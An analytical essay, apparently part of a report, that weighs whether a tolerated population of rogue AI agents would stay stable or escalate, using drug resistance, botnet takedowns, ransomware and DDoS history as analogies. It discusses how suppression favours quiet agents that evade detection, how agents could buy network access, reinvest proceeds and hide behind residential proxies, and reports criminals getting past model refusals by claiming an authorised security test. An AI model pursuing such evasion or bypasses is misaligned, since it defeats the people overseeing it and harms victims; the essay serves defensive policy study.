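Drug resistance is a better comparison for shutdowns, because antibiotics kill bacteria or stop them from growing. A dose that kills only some of the bacteria favors resistant ones, provided that resistance protects them more than it slows their growth. The quiet variant in the example meets the same condition, because it gives up 0.30 units of growth a month to avoid 0.45 units of removal.

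Bull and Antia distinguish two ways a pathogen could respond to treatment. It could grow faster to make up for its losses, which would make it more dangerous to untreated hosts. Or it could escape the treatment, for example by keeping the drug out or changing the molecule the drug attacks, which need not make it more harmful. They find overwhelming evidence that resistance usually comes from escape. Some bacteria even survive antibiotics by hardly growing. In one exception, a more virulent line of a rodent malaria parasite both grew faster and spread better under low doses of a drug.

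By analogy with bacteria exposed to antibiotics, suppression would be more likely to produce agents that are hard to find than agents that are more destructive. Some might do almost nothing for long periods. A mutation that lets a bacterium survive treatment usually works against only one drug or a group of related drugs, so doctors combine drugs that work in different ways. Combining unrelated detection methods could help for the same reason. If one variant in a thousand could avoid each of two such methods, only about one in a million would avoid both. A stronger base model could weaken this defence, because general skill at planning and investigation, which bacteria lack, might help an agent against every method at once.

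Farmers who grow crops engineered to produce an insecticide often plant ordinary crops nearby as a refuge to slow resistance. Susceptible insects survive there and mate with resistant ones, and if resistance requires a gene from both parents, most of the offspring remain susceptible. Sparing some loud agents wouldn't work this way, since agents don't mate. Loud agents could hold back quiet ones only by using up resources the quiet ones need, and in the example above that would mean tolerating at least 66,700 loud agents.

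### How botnets changed after takedowns

Criminals have been rebuilding botnets after takedowns for about two decades. Early botnets relied on a central server for instructions, so defenders could cut off the infected machines by seizing it. The Storm botnet, which appeared in January 2007, instead passed instructions from one infected machine to another. Later that year its operators began encrypting this traffic, which made the network harder for researchers to follow.

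By late 2011, the operators of GameOver Zeus had also spread control across the infected machines. The program grew out of Zeus, which stole bank details and relied on central servers. In June 2014, police and security firms announced that they had given the infected machines false information about their neighbours and taken over the network. Within six weeks, a new version appeared that had abandoned the peer-to-peer network and returned to servers, which it found by generating a changing list of addresses.

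Emotet changed less after police in several countries seized hundreds of its servers in January 2021. It returned that November, when its operators installed it on machines already infected with another program, TrickBot. It still relied on central servers but used stronger encryption.

These histories are good evidence that takedowns provoke adaptation but weak evidence about selection, because people did the adapting. They could see what had failed, write new code and wait until they were ready to use it. Selection may have played a small part, since programmers had more reason to copy designs that had survived. A rogue population without human operators would have to identify and fix its own failures, and its agents might not know which of their habits had exposed them.

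The changes also brought new weaknesses. A peer-to-peer botnet has no central server to seize, but it has to accept information from machines its operators don't control, which defenders exploited to take over GameOver Zeus. When its operators gave up that structure, defenders could again block or seize their servers. Suppression therefore didn't push these botnets steadily towards a design that nobody could disrupt.

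### Whether the survivors are more dangerous

Suppression also reduces the number of new variants by keeping the population small. Suppose one new agent in 50,000 differs from its parent in a way that makes it quiet. A population of 10,000 loud agents, each adding 0.60 new agents a month, would produce a quiet one about every eight months. A population of 1,000 would take about seven years. Even at the low removal rate for quiet agents, a third of these new lineages would die out by chance before becoming established. Strong early suppression could therefore end a population before it adapts, whereas years of moderate suppression would give it many more chances to do so. Keeping the population small helps much less if agents can change themselves deliberately or if people keep launching new kinds.

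Staying quiet also limits what an agent can do. Suppose each loud agent steals $500 a month and each quiet one only $50, because larger thefts attract attention. When the quiet variant takes over under scarcity, the population grows from 8,300 to 66,700 and becomes much harder to remove, but monthly losses fall from about $4.2 million to $3.3 million.

Selection could then favour capability if skilled agents are better at staying hidden. Suppose agents on two base models each add 0.50 units a month, but defenders remove 45% of agents on the weaker model and 35% of those on the stronger one each month. Starting from 1% of the population, agents on the stronger model would make up half of it in just under four years. Without suppression, neither model would have an advantage. If the stronger model needed more expensive hardware and its agents added only 0.40 units a month, it would lose its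 advantage, because both groups would grow by a net 0.05 units per agent each month.

The danger is greatest when a new model lets agents do more harm without becoming easier to detect. If the 66,700 quiet agents learned to steal $500 a month as discreetly as they had stolen $50, monthly losses would rise from $3.3 million to about $33 million. Suppression would have filled the population with agents that defenders rarely catch, though it wouldn't have made them better at stealing.

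## Ransomware from consumer nuisance to infrastructure extortion

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand money to unlock them. Many gangs now also steal the files and threaten to publish them. The history of ransomware shows what happened to a threat that authorities lived with for years while each attack was small, but it can't show how AI agents would behave, because people run these gangs. Under the stability view, the harm would have stayed limited, while under the escalation view it would have grown as attackers obtained stronger tools.

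### From floppy disks to a fuel pipeline

In December 1989 an American biologist, Joseph Popp, mailed about 20,000 floppy disks labeled as information about AIDS. After a computer restarted about 90 times, the program on the disk scrambled the computer's file names and displayed a demand for $189, to be sent to a post office box in Panama. Specialists soon wrote software to undo the damage, and police arrested Popp early in 1990.

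Ransomware remained a minor crime until CryptoLocker appeared in September 2013. Its encryption was sound, so victims without backups lost their files unless they paid a ransom, usually about $300 in bitcoin or prepaid vouchers. CryptoLocker spread through the GameOver Zeus botnet and stopped when police took over the botnet in June 2014. By then it had infected more than 234,000 computers, according to the US Justice Department, and imitators soon replaced it. In 2015 an FBI official told a conference in Boston that the bureau often advised victims to pay.

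In May 2017 a self-spreading program called WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days, and British hospitals had to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. WannaCry used an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and an anonymous group had published a month earlier. In June, NotPetya used the same exploit and caused about $10 billion in damage, by the White House's estimate.

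That leak resembles the release of a strong open-weight model, because it suddenly gave anyone an ability that few had possessed. The harm was immediate, but the attacks brought in little money. WannaCry demanded ransoms of $300 to $600 and collected less than $200,000 in total. NotPetya only posed as ransomware, since its victims couldn't recover their files by paying. The American and British governments attributed it to Russian military intelligence. Microsoft had already issued a patch, so the exploit became less useful as owners updated their computers.

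The more lasting growth came from choosing richer victims. Gangs began to break into a single organisation, spend days or weeks finding its important systems and backups, and set a ransom it could afford. Developers also recruited affiliates, who carried out the attacks and typically kept 70% to 80% of each ransom. In November 2019 the Maze gang stole files from the security company Allied Universal before encrypting them, demanded about $2.3 million, and published some of the files when the company didn't pay. Backups alone no longer protected victims, and other gangs copied the method within months.

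In May 2021 the DarkSide gang attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carried about 45% of the fuel used on the US east coast. The company shut the pipeline for five days and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. In February 2024 an affiliate of another gang, ALPHV (also called BlackCat), broke into Change Healthcare, which handles payments for much of the American health system. Many pharmacies and hospitals couldn't bill insurers for weeks. Its parent company, UnitedHealth, paid a $22 million ransom and estimated that the attack cost it about $3 billion that year. It eventually reported that the attack had affected about 190 million people.

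That ransom was exceptional, at about 70,000 times CryptoLocker's usual demand. The median ransomware payment is a fairer comparison. In 2024 it was $155,257, about 500 times what CryptoLocker demanded, according to FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), which analyses the suspicious payments that financial institutions report to the US Treasury.

### What made ransomware grow

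Five changes explain much of this growth, and most have a counterpart in a rogue AI population.

Cryptocurrency solved Popp's problem of collecting the money. Bitcoin accounted for 97% of the ransomware payments in FinCEN's data. A rogue agent could use it as easily as a person can, since opening a wallet requires no identity documents. But bitcoin transactions are public, and US investigators recovered within a month most of the bitcoin that Colonial had paid.

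Ransomware criminals could succeed without every necessary skill because they divided the work. Besides developers and affiliates, the trade includes access brokers, who break into networks and sell access to them. Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026), which traces cryptocurrency payments, reports that unusually large payments to brokers tend to precede rises in ransom payments by about 30 days. The average price of access fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, although control of a large company's network still costs much more. An AI agent that couldn't break into a company's network could buy access from the same brokers, so tests of its hacking skill alone would underestimate what it could do.

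Gangs also reinvested their proceeds. Messages leaked from the Conti gang in 2022 showed that it paid salaries to programmers and negotiators. Agents could similarly spend stolen money on computing power and access, or save it until inference became cheaper. They might reinvest a larger share than criminals do, because an agent instructed to spread has no reason to buy luxuries.

The comparison between ransomware gangs and rogue AI agents is less exact for safe havens. Russia doesn't extradite its citizens and has rarely prosecuted gangs that avoid Russian targets. An agent doesn't need to avoid arrest, but it needs a hosting company that ignores complaints. Such companies already serve ransomware gangs, and Chainalysis describes sanctions in 2025 against three of them, Media Land, Aeza Group and Zservers. A government that tolerates criminals because it has some power over them might be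 less willing to tolerate agents that nobody controls.

Finally, the number of valuable targets grew. Companies and hospitals moved more of their work onto connected computers, so an interruption did them more harm and gave attackers more leverage. This trend would also help rogue agents, even if the agents themselves did not improve.

None of these five changes required much better malware. A rogue AI population could likewise become more harmful while its base models stay the same. The harm might also grow faster than it did with ransomware, because language models can learn from published accounts of methods that took criminals decades to work out.

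### Why payments and attacks moved apart

Chainalysis's payment totals and FinCEN's incident counts both peaked in 2023. The table's earlier totals come from IBM's *Ransomware payouts hit all-time high, but that’s not the whole story*. The share of ransoms paid, also a Chainalysis estimate, comes from Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*.

| Year | Payments worldwide (Chainalysis) | US incidents (FinCEN) | Share of ransoms paid (Chainalysis) |
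|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $983 million | 1,403 | – |
| 2022 | $567 million | 1,206 | 78.9% |
| 2023 | $1.1 billion, later about $1.25 billion | 1,512 | 72.2% |
| 2024 | $892 million | 1,476 | 63.8% |
| 2025 | $820 million so far | – | 28% |

The 2025 total is likely to rise, because Chainalysis keeps identifying more of the wallets that gangs use. It first put 2024 payments at $813 million, and it expects the 2025 figure to approach or exceed $900 million. Payments therefore may not have fallen in 2025, but they were well below the 2023 peak.

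The number of victims that gangs claimed rose by 50% in 2025. Most such counts come from leak sites, where gangs name victims to put pressure on them. SANS Institute's *Are Ransomware Victims Paying Less?* points out that more names on these sites could mean that fewer victims are paying. Suppose gangs attack 1,000 organisations a year, demand $100,000 from each and name those that refuse. If 600 pay, the gangs collect $60 million and name 400. If only 300 pay the next year, the gangs collect $30 million and name 700, a 75% rise in named victims with no change in the number of attacks.

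Some gangs also exaggerate by reposting old victims or copying names from rivals' sites. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Hit Record Monthly High in November* (2026) reports 1,122 claimed attacks that month, 74 of which victims had so far confirmed. Many victims never confirm an attack, so the other claims weren't necessarily false. Complaints to the FBI, which don't depend on gangs' claims, rose 14%, from 3,156 in 2024 to 3,611 in 2025, according to SC Media (2026). That suggests a real increase in attacks, though a much smaller one than the gangs claimed.

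Gangs have also turned to smaller organisations, hoping they will pay faster, while better backups and detection have made it easier for victims to refuse. Coveware by Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) reports that 19% of the victims the company advised in the second quarter of 2026 paid, down from 36% two years earlier.

The trend in refusals is more reliable than any single percentage. Chainalysis's estimate of the share of victims who paid in 2024 is about twice Coveware's, so its fall to 28% in 2025 may partly reflect its estimation method. Surveys give even higher figures. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) describes a survey by the security firm Semperis in which 59% of respondents had paid at least once. But many victims had suffered several attacks in a year, and a victim that paid once and refused twice would still count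 as having paid.

### What the police operations achieved

In December 2023 the FBI seized ALPHV's websites and offered more than 500 victims a decryption tool. ALPHV responded by dropping its rule against attacking hospitals, and the attack on Change Healthcare followed two months later. The gang's leaders then disappeared with the $22 million ransom without paying the affiliate who had carried out the attack.

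Also in February 2024, British, American and other police seized servers belonging to LockBit, another large gang. They found stolen data that victims had paid LockBit to delete. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) says that many advisers had recommended paying because they assumed the gang had a financial reason to keep its promises. The discovery gave later victims a reason not to pay. LockBit put up a new site within a week, but many affiliates no longer trusted it.

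FinCEN links these police operations to a one-third fall in reported ransomware payments, from about $1.1 billion in 2023 to $734 million in 2024. The number of incidents fell by only 2%. The operations can't account for the whole fall in payments, because Chainalysis's figures show that victims had begun to pay less often before the police acted.

The affiliate trade suffered more lasting damage. A summary in Coveware's *Ransomware Quarterly Reports* says the model "has not recovered from law enforcement disruption". But many criminals carried on alone or in small groups, and Chainalysis cites counts of as many as 85 active gangs in 2025. Police have since put more effort into disrupting the services gangs share, such as hosting and the programs that install malware. Chainalysis says this has raised the gangs' costs but has not drastically reduced the number of attacks.

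DarkSide, the gang whose attack stopped the Colonial pipeline, announced within a week of the attack that it was closing, after American officials had made it a priority. The pressure broke up the gang, but some of its people apparently helped build ALPHV, which later disrupted American health care. In 2022 the FBI reported that many of ALPHV's developers and money launderers had links to DarkSide.

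### Whether the harm levelled off

Ransom payments levelled off below their peak, but they are a small part of the harm. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped production in several countries and did an estimated £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) of damage, three times all the ransom payments Chainalysis has traced for the year. The casino company MGM refused to pay after a 2023 attack and still estimated its losses at more than $100 million, according to ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*. Nobody publishes a reliable worldwide total for such losses, so it is unclear whether overall harm has risen or fallen since 2023.

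The form of the harm has changed more clearly. In the second quarter of 2026, 76% of the cases Coveware by Veeam handled involved stolen data, while the share that reached encryption or other disruption fell to 42%, from 58% a quarter earlier. Theft disrupts the work of a hospital or factory less, but it can expose patients and customers for years. It also makes extortion less profitable in some cases, since only 15% of victims paid when attackers stole data without encrypting anything.

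A few large payments can hide that weakness. Coveware found that the average payment nearly tripled that quarter, to $1.88 million, while the median halved to $150,000. One gang was collecting large sums from law firms without needing any advance in malware, sometimes by sending people disguised as IT staff into their offices.

### AI in real attacks and in demonstrations

In August 2025 the security firm ESET reported finding PromptLock, which it called the first AI-powered ransomware. The program used an open-weight model to write its attack scripts as it ran. Researchers at New York University later said they had built it as a prototype, and it had no known victims.

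The same month, Anthropic reported a real case in which one criminal used its coding assistant, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. The criminal still directed the campaign, but the model helped to break into networks, choose which data to steal and decide how much to demand.

An AI agent did more of the work in an attack that the security firm Sysdig disclosed on 1 July 2026. Michael Clark (2026) called it agentic ransomware in *JADEPUFFER*. According to ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'*, the agent exploited a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, then collected passwords and took over a database. When one login failed, it found a working fix in 31 seconds. But a person had set up the infrastructure, obtained the first credentials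 and chosen the victim. WatchGuard's *Ransomware Tracker (Entry #356): JADEPUFFER* notes that Sysdig is the only source for most of what is known.

The agent was better at intrusion than at extortion. It encrypted 1,342 configuration files with a random key that it didn't save, so the victim couldn't have recovered them by paying. Hindustan Times' *World’s first agentic AI ransomware attack, and an unchartered territory* quotes Clark's suggestion that the model may have invented the payment details, because the bitcoin address in its ransom note also appears as an example in technical documentation. If so, any ransom would have gone to a stranger. A rogue population that made this mistake would do damage without earning anything to support itself.

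Experienced criminals supervise their models more closely. In October 2026, researchers described seven exposed servers used by affiliates of the INC and The Gentlemen gangs. Infobae's *Hackers sin experiencia usan IA para armar bandas de secuestro de datos* (2026) says the servers held 8,257 AI messages and data on 62 organisations. The affiliates had spent more than $23,920 on AI services, or about $386 per organisation. When a model refused a request, they told it the job was an authorised security test. Judging by the logs, a person approved each step.

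*3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu, 2026) reports another real attack, in which a person and an AI agent shared the work. It was the first such case that Baciu's firm, Bitdefender, had investigated. Recorded Future (2026) concluded that in the first half of 2026 AI was "mostly additive to established intrusion tradecraft", meaning that it helped attackers with familiar methods more than it gave them new ones.

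AI may still be increasing the number of attackers. The security firm NCC Group counted 1,049 claimed attacks in October 2026 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Ransomware Attacks Surge 23% in October Following Record Quarter*, 2026), up from 749 in May. NCC links the rise to criminals using AI to find weaknesses faster. According to Infobae, the security firm ReliaQuest traced one new gang to a teenager with no experience who had collected more than $800,000 in under two weeks. This case doesn't show how much of the wider increase AI caused, and NCC cautions that some apparently new gangs may be experienced criminals using a new name.

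Ransomware grew from $300 demands to shutting down a pipeline before any of these cases, so its history supports the escalation view's warning about toleration more than its emphasis on stronger models. Police and victims together pushed payments down from their peak, which suggests that such growth can be reversed. But much of that drop came from victims refusing to pay, and a rogue agent that empties bank accounts doesn't need its victims to cooperate.

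## Botnets from infected PCs to internet-connected devices

Ransomware gangs did more harm mainly by choosing richer victims, whereas botnets grew because people bought millions of poorly protected devices and connected them to faster lines. A botnet's operators use its hijacked computers to send spam, generate fake views of adverts and rent out the owners' internet connections. They also use them for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines send a website or network so much traffic that it can't serve anybody else.

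The size of such a flood depends on three numbers:

attack size = machines in the botnet × share usable at once × bandwidth per machine

Bandwidth here is the amount of data a machine can send each second. If half of 200,000 machines are usable and each sends 4 megabits a second, the flood is 400 gigabits a second.

### From Storm to Mirai

Early botnets consisted of Windows PCs and were hard to measure. Some estimates of the Storm botnet in 2007 reached 50 million machines, but Brandon Enright of the University of California, San Diego, put it at about 1.5 million that July, with only about 200,000 reachable at any one time. Conficker infected several million PCs from late 2008, but its operators used it for little more than some spam and fake antivirus software. Srizbi, with only about 400,000 machines, sent more than half of all botnet spam.

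Mirai, which appeared in August 2016, ran on cameras, video recorders and home routers. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reconstructed how it spread. An infected device contacted random internet addresses and tried to log in with factory-set username and password pairs from a list of 62. When a login worked, the device reported it to a server, and a separate program installed Mirai on the new device. The botnet had 64,500 devices within 20 hours and levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 in September.

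On 21 September Mirai hit the journalist Brian Krebs's site, Krebs on Security, with 623 gigabits of traffic a second, about twice the size of the largest attack publicly disclosed until then. The French hosting company OVH reported attacks of more than 1 terabit (1,000 gigabits) a second that month, according to Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*. In October an attack on Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, disrupted access to Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. Antonakakis and colleagues think the attacker was probably targeting gaming services that used Dyn.

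Mirai peaked at 600,000 devices in late November, after both attacks, and no single operator controlled them all. Somebody had published the program's source code on 30 September, and the researchers found 33 groups of command servers that shared no infrastructure. Rival versions removed one another from infected devices.

Most of this took little skill, and Antonakakis and colleagues describe the methods as "novice". The more inventive operators did not always do better. The group of servers with the most traffic, which was used in the Dyn attack, showed no sign of changes to its code. The operators of another group kept adding passwords, but it ranked only 19th of the 33 groups.

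### TV boxes and the record attacks

Cheap Android television boxes were the next large pool of devices. Many were sold with the BadBox 2.0 malware already installed during manufacture or supply. Google sued the botnet's unnamed operators in July 2025 and said it contained more than 10 million devices. The operators used it mainly for advertising fraud and for residential proxy services, which route a customer's traffic through somebody else's home connection.

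Kimwolf, an offshoot of the Aisuru botnet, spread through those proxy services. A home router normally shields the devices behind it from outsiders. But Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) explains that a common flaw in the proxy services let Kimwolf's operators use an infected box to attack other Android devices in the same home. Kimwolf infected millions of boxes "virtually overnight".

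The Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets set the latest attack records. Techzine's *Aisuru botnet breaks DDoS record with 31.4 Tbps attack* reports that Microsoft attributed an attack of 15.72 terabits a second, from 500,000 internet addresses, to Aisuru. Another Aisuru attack reached 29.7 terabits a second, a record at the time. The largest publicly disclosed attack reached 31.4 terabits a second in late 2025. The Hacker News' *AISURU/Kimwolf Botnet Launches Record-Setting 31.4 Tbps DDoS Attack* (2026) says that it lasted 35 seconds and dates it to November, but Techzine dates it to 19 December.

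### How much more devices and faster connections explain

The record attack was about 50 times as large as the one on Krebs nine years earlier. Nobody published the number of machines in either attack, so we can't tell how much of the growth came from more machines and how much from more bandwidth per machine.

Google counted 158,839 addresses in another Mirai attack on Krebs's site four days later. If about as many devices took part in the larger attack, each sent about 3.9 megabits a second, and between half and four-fifths of the botnet was usable at once. That share is much higher than Enright's estimates imply for Storm, probably in part because people switch off PCs more often than cameras. In the attack on Microsoft, each address sent about 31 megabits a second. At that rate, the record attack would have needed about a million devices, or roughly half of Kimwolf.

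The number of connected devices grew more slowly. The research firm Gartner forecast 6.4 billion for 2016, and IoT Analytics estimated 21.1 billion for 2025, 3.3 times as many, though the two firms may count different things. Figures for household upload speeds are even rougher, because Ookla, which runs Speedtest, began its global index only in 2017 and later changed its method. Based on its data, upload speeds appear to have risen three- to fourfold, so the table uses 3.5.

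| | Krebs attack, 2016 | Record attack, 2025 | Growth | Growth in devices or connection speeds | Growth left to explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines taking part | 159,000 | about 1 million | 6.3 times | 3.3 times | 1.9 times |
| Megabits a second from each | 3.9 | 31 | 8 times | about 3.5 times | 2.3 times |
| Attack size | 623 gigabits | 31.4 terabits | 50 times | about 12 times | 4.4 times |

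More devices and faster connections would together have raised the Krebs attack to about 7 terabits a second, less than a quarter of the record. The same increases applied to OVH's figure of 1 terabit a second would give nearly 12. Either way, more devices and faster connections explain a large part of the growth but leave a factor of roughly three to four unexplained.

The growth in attack size that more devices and faster connections don't explain came mostly in 2025. According to The Hacker News, attacks at the end of that year were more than 700% larger than the large attacks of late 2024. That implies about 4 terabits a second for late 2024, and the largest attack that Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from floods of traffic, had disclosed by then was 5.6 terabits a second. Attacks had therefore grown six- to ninefold in the eight years to late 2024, about as much as the growth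 in devices and connection speeds would produce by itself. Over the next year they grew at least fivefold, while those two trends could have added only about 30%.

In 2025, botnet operators gained access to better machines. About half of Mirai's infections were in South America and Southeast Asia, often on slow connections. By March 2026, the United States alone had hundreds of thousands of devices in Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets. Kimwolf also got into home networks that earlier botnets couldn't enter. Finding a way in took more insight than guessing factory passwords, but the operators didn't have to create the opening, because proxy companies and manufacturers had already put vulnerable software on millions of boxes. Those boxes had been accumulating for years before anyone used them to send record floods of traffic.

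Attackers can also raise the bandwidth per machine by hijacking servers. A camera can upload a few megabits a second, while a cloud server can send gigabits (Woollacott, 2026, *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’*). A server sending 1 gigabit a second produces as much traffic as about 32 of the devices that attacked Microsoft. The security firm Link11 counted 42% fewer attacks in the first half of 2026, but the largest was 85% bigger.

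### Whether the harm grew with the attacks

Harm has not grown in proportion to attack size. The 2016 flood knocked Krebs's site offline until Google took over its protection. The far larger record attack in 2025 didn't trigger an internal alert at Cloudflare, whose systems blocked it automatically. TechRadar's *The biggest DDoS attack ever has been detected* said readers had probably barely noticed it.

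Defenders added capacity at about the same pace as attackers. Cloudflare put its network's capacity at about 15 terabits a second in 2017 and 500 terabits a second in 2026. An attack like the one on OVH would have used about 7% of the 2017 capacity, and the record attack would have used about 6% of the 2026 capacity. The stability view predicts this result, and defenders achieved it without making the botnets any smaller. But Cloudflare's capacity is spread over more than 330 cities, so far less than 500 terabits a second is available to absorb an attack that arrives mostly in one region.

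Cloudflare (2026) says that an attack of 100 gigabits a second can knock most data centres offline if they don't have this protection. The Krebs attack could have done that to six of them at once, and the record attack to more than 300.

Internet providers stop only a minority of attacks. The security company Netscout recorded 9.1 million attacks in the first half of 2026, nearly a quarter more than a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *DDoS attacks can knock services offline before links reach capacity* (2026). Providers acted against 23% of them, up from 22%. The number they did not act against therefore rose from about 5.7 million to 7 million, although some of those targets will have had their own protection. Some of the largest attacks overwhelmed parts of providers' routers and cut off customers who were not targets. Carriers also had trouble with attack traffic leaving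 their own networks, according to Gibson's *Massive surge in high-capacity DDoS attacks* (2026).

Most attacks are far smaller than this. In the third quarter of 2026, 98% of the attacks Cloudflare blocked stayed under 1 gigabit a second. A flood of 100 megabits a second can overwhelm a single server. At the rates in the table, producing that much traffic took about 26 devices in 2016 and takes four now, so a botnet of a few hundred machines can carry out most of the attacks that ordinary customers pay for.

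No good data series shows whether total harm has risen. Cloudflare and Netscout count attacks, but their totals also depend on how many networks they monitor. There appears to be no yearly count of the hours lost to outages or of their cost. Individual losses look modest beside those from ransomware. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) says that Aisuru, Kimwolf and the two other botnets launched hundreds of thousands of attacks, and that some victims lost tens of thousands of dollars each. This evidence is consistent with botnets being a bounded nuisance for well-protected targets, but it doesn't settle whether the same is true for everyone else.

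Counts of flooding attacks also leave out much of what these botnets do. Proxy services route advertising fraud and attempted account takeovers through hijacked devices. A rogue agent could also rent such a connection, which would make its traffic appear to come from an ordinary home.

### What the takedowns of 2026 achieved

On 19 March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities seized servers and domains used by the botnets Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, which together had infected more than three million devices. In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man from Ottawa whom prosecutors accuse of running Kimwolf.

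The number of very large attacks rose after the March operation before it fell. Cloudflare blocked 130 attacks of more than 1 terabit a second in the first quarter and 805 in the second. Cloudflare's (2026) third-quarter report counts 251 and suggests that the takedown may explain the drop, though the delay between the two makes this uncertain. Some of the second-quarter surge may have come from reflection attacks, in which an attacker sends small requests in the victim's name to other people's servers, which send the victim much larger replies. One reflection method surged in the second quarter and almost disappeared in the third. Netscout, however, attributes much of the growth in very large attacks to the operators of these botnets and their successors.

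New botnets such as Dysphoria and Evooo1Bot have since appeared, and descendants of Mirai's code are still in use ten years after its release. In August 2026 alone, Cloudflare blocked 57 million gigabytes of traffic that it classified as Mirai, about a fifth of all the network-level flood traffic it blocked that quarter.

Removing the weakness that let a botnet spread has worked at least as well as seizing its servers. After the security startup Synthient published its research on Kimwolf in January 2026, dozens of proxy providers repaired their networks. That helped break the botnet into much smaller pieces, so each operator had fewer machines to use at once. Mirai also shrank to about 100,000 devices by February 2017, apparently because some internet providers had acted. Infections on Telefónica Colombia's network, once the largest source, fell by 98.5%.

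Infected devices are harder to repair when the malware comes from the manufacturer. On 2 November 2026 Google announced that it and several partners had shut down the servers behind XCPE, a botnet of 1.3 million television boxes. Google attributes the malware to Videostrong Technology, a Chinese company that made many of the boxes. Help Net Security's *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it* (2026) explains that the malware reinstalls itself from a protected part of the device, so the owner can't simply delete it. The operation also targeted servers that controlled other malware, and Google expects this to cut off criminals' access to at least 10 million more devices.

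Mediasat's *Google accuses Videostrong of infecting 1.3 million TV boxes* (2026) reports Google's warning that one-off takedowns won't solve the problem because the groups involved quickly find new ways to install their programs. One of the modules on the XCPE boxes belonged to NetNut, a proxy service whose domains the FBI had seized in July.

### Why more devices need not mean more agents

The botnet record supports one part of the escalation view, that a tolerated threat can grow because its surroundings change, even if its operators learn little. Manufacturers kept selling poorly secured devices and households kept buying faster connections, so operators using much the same methods could send larger floods of traffic each year. A rogue AI population might benefit similarly if companies installed more servers with powerful GPUs and protected them badly.

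Sending junk traffic takes almost no computing power, so even a camera can do this work in a botnet. Running a useful AI model takes far more, so even millions of hijacked television boxes could support little AI activity. The 3.3-fold growth in connected devices is therefore a poor guide to how many agents could run on hijacked hardware. A better guide would be the number of household devices with enough memory and processing power for a capable model, which could grow much faster or slower than the total.

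Weak devices can also pool their traffic into one large flood, whereas weak agents can't always combine to do a strong agent's job. Agents could still use cameras and television boxes to hide their traffic or flood a target, while the model ran on a few better machines. A growing supply of insecure devices would then increase the damage each agent could do without increasing the number of agents.

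## Whether defenders improve at the same pace

Cloudflare's customers stayed online through the record floods because the company had expanded its network about as fast as the botnets had grown. A similar race could hold back a rogue AI population. The agents would mostly run on models that developers have already published, while the developers and their partners would have newer ones. If progress in AI strengthens both sides but reaches defenders sooner, the agents could become more capable every year without ever gaining on them. This is probably the best argument for the stability view, and it has four premises:

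1. The developers with the most computing power are the first to reach each new level of capability.
2. They stay ahead as that capability spreads.
3. Defenders put the stronger models to use before the agents get equivalent ones.
4. The harm depends on how the two sides compare, not on how capable either of them is.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why the leading developers might stay ahead. Better hardware and algorithms make it cheaper to train a model to a given standard. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy, for example, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. As prices fall, more people can afford the old capability, but the same improvements let the biggest spenders train better models than before.

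The leaders' advantage shrinks for skills that have a ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, which software has done with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. Writing a convincing fraudulent email may also have a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues point out that even at a ceiling, the leaders can run more copies of their models. A hidden rogue population would be short of the hardware to do this. But the basic model in their paper assumes that everyone trains their own AI. Rogue agents would download theirs, so how far they lag behind the best AI also depends on when developers choose to publish their models.

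### What a constant lead is worth

If capability doubles every d months and the open-weight lag is L months, defenders who use the newest closed model have an advantage over agents on the best open one of

2^(L/d)

If the agents lag defenders by four months and capability doubles every four months, defenders are always twice as capable as the agents. The table keeps the lag at four months and varies the doubling time.

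| Doubling time | Defenders' advantage | Rise in the agents' capability in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 times | 16 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 8 times |
| 7 months | 1.5 times | 3.3 times |

These figures are only illustrative. METR's estimates of the doubling time have ranged from about three to seven months, depending on the years they cover, and they are based on the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that models can finish. A model that can finish tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as good at finding intruders. The lag is also uncertain. If agents have to wait eight months for a model small enough to hide, a four-month doubling time gives defenders a fourfold advantage in task length.

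The defenders' advantage stays constant in every row, but the agents become more capable. At the middle rate, agents that can finish a one-hour job today could finish an eight-hour job a year from now, while defenders would go from two-hour jobs to 16-hour jobs. The argument for stability depends on a two-to-one lead protecting people equally well at both levels.

### Using the lag to prepare

A lead also gives defenders time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the gap between the best models and the widely available ones an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. She distinguishes the moving frontier from a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. Only a few companies can reach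 the frontier at any time, but the cost of a fixed capability falls quickly once somebody has reached it, so trying to keep it from spreading becomes steadily harder and more intrusive.

Nuclear weapons are easier to control than AI because they require enriched uranium. Even so, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that stopping their spread has taken decades of diplomacy, an inspection agency and sometimes military confrontation. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have argued that AI policy should focus instead on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

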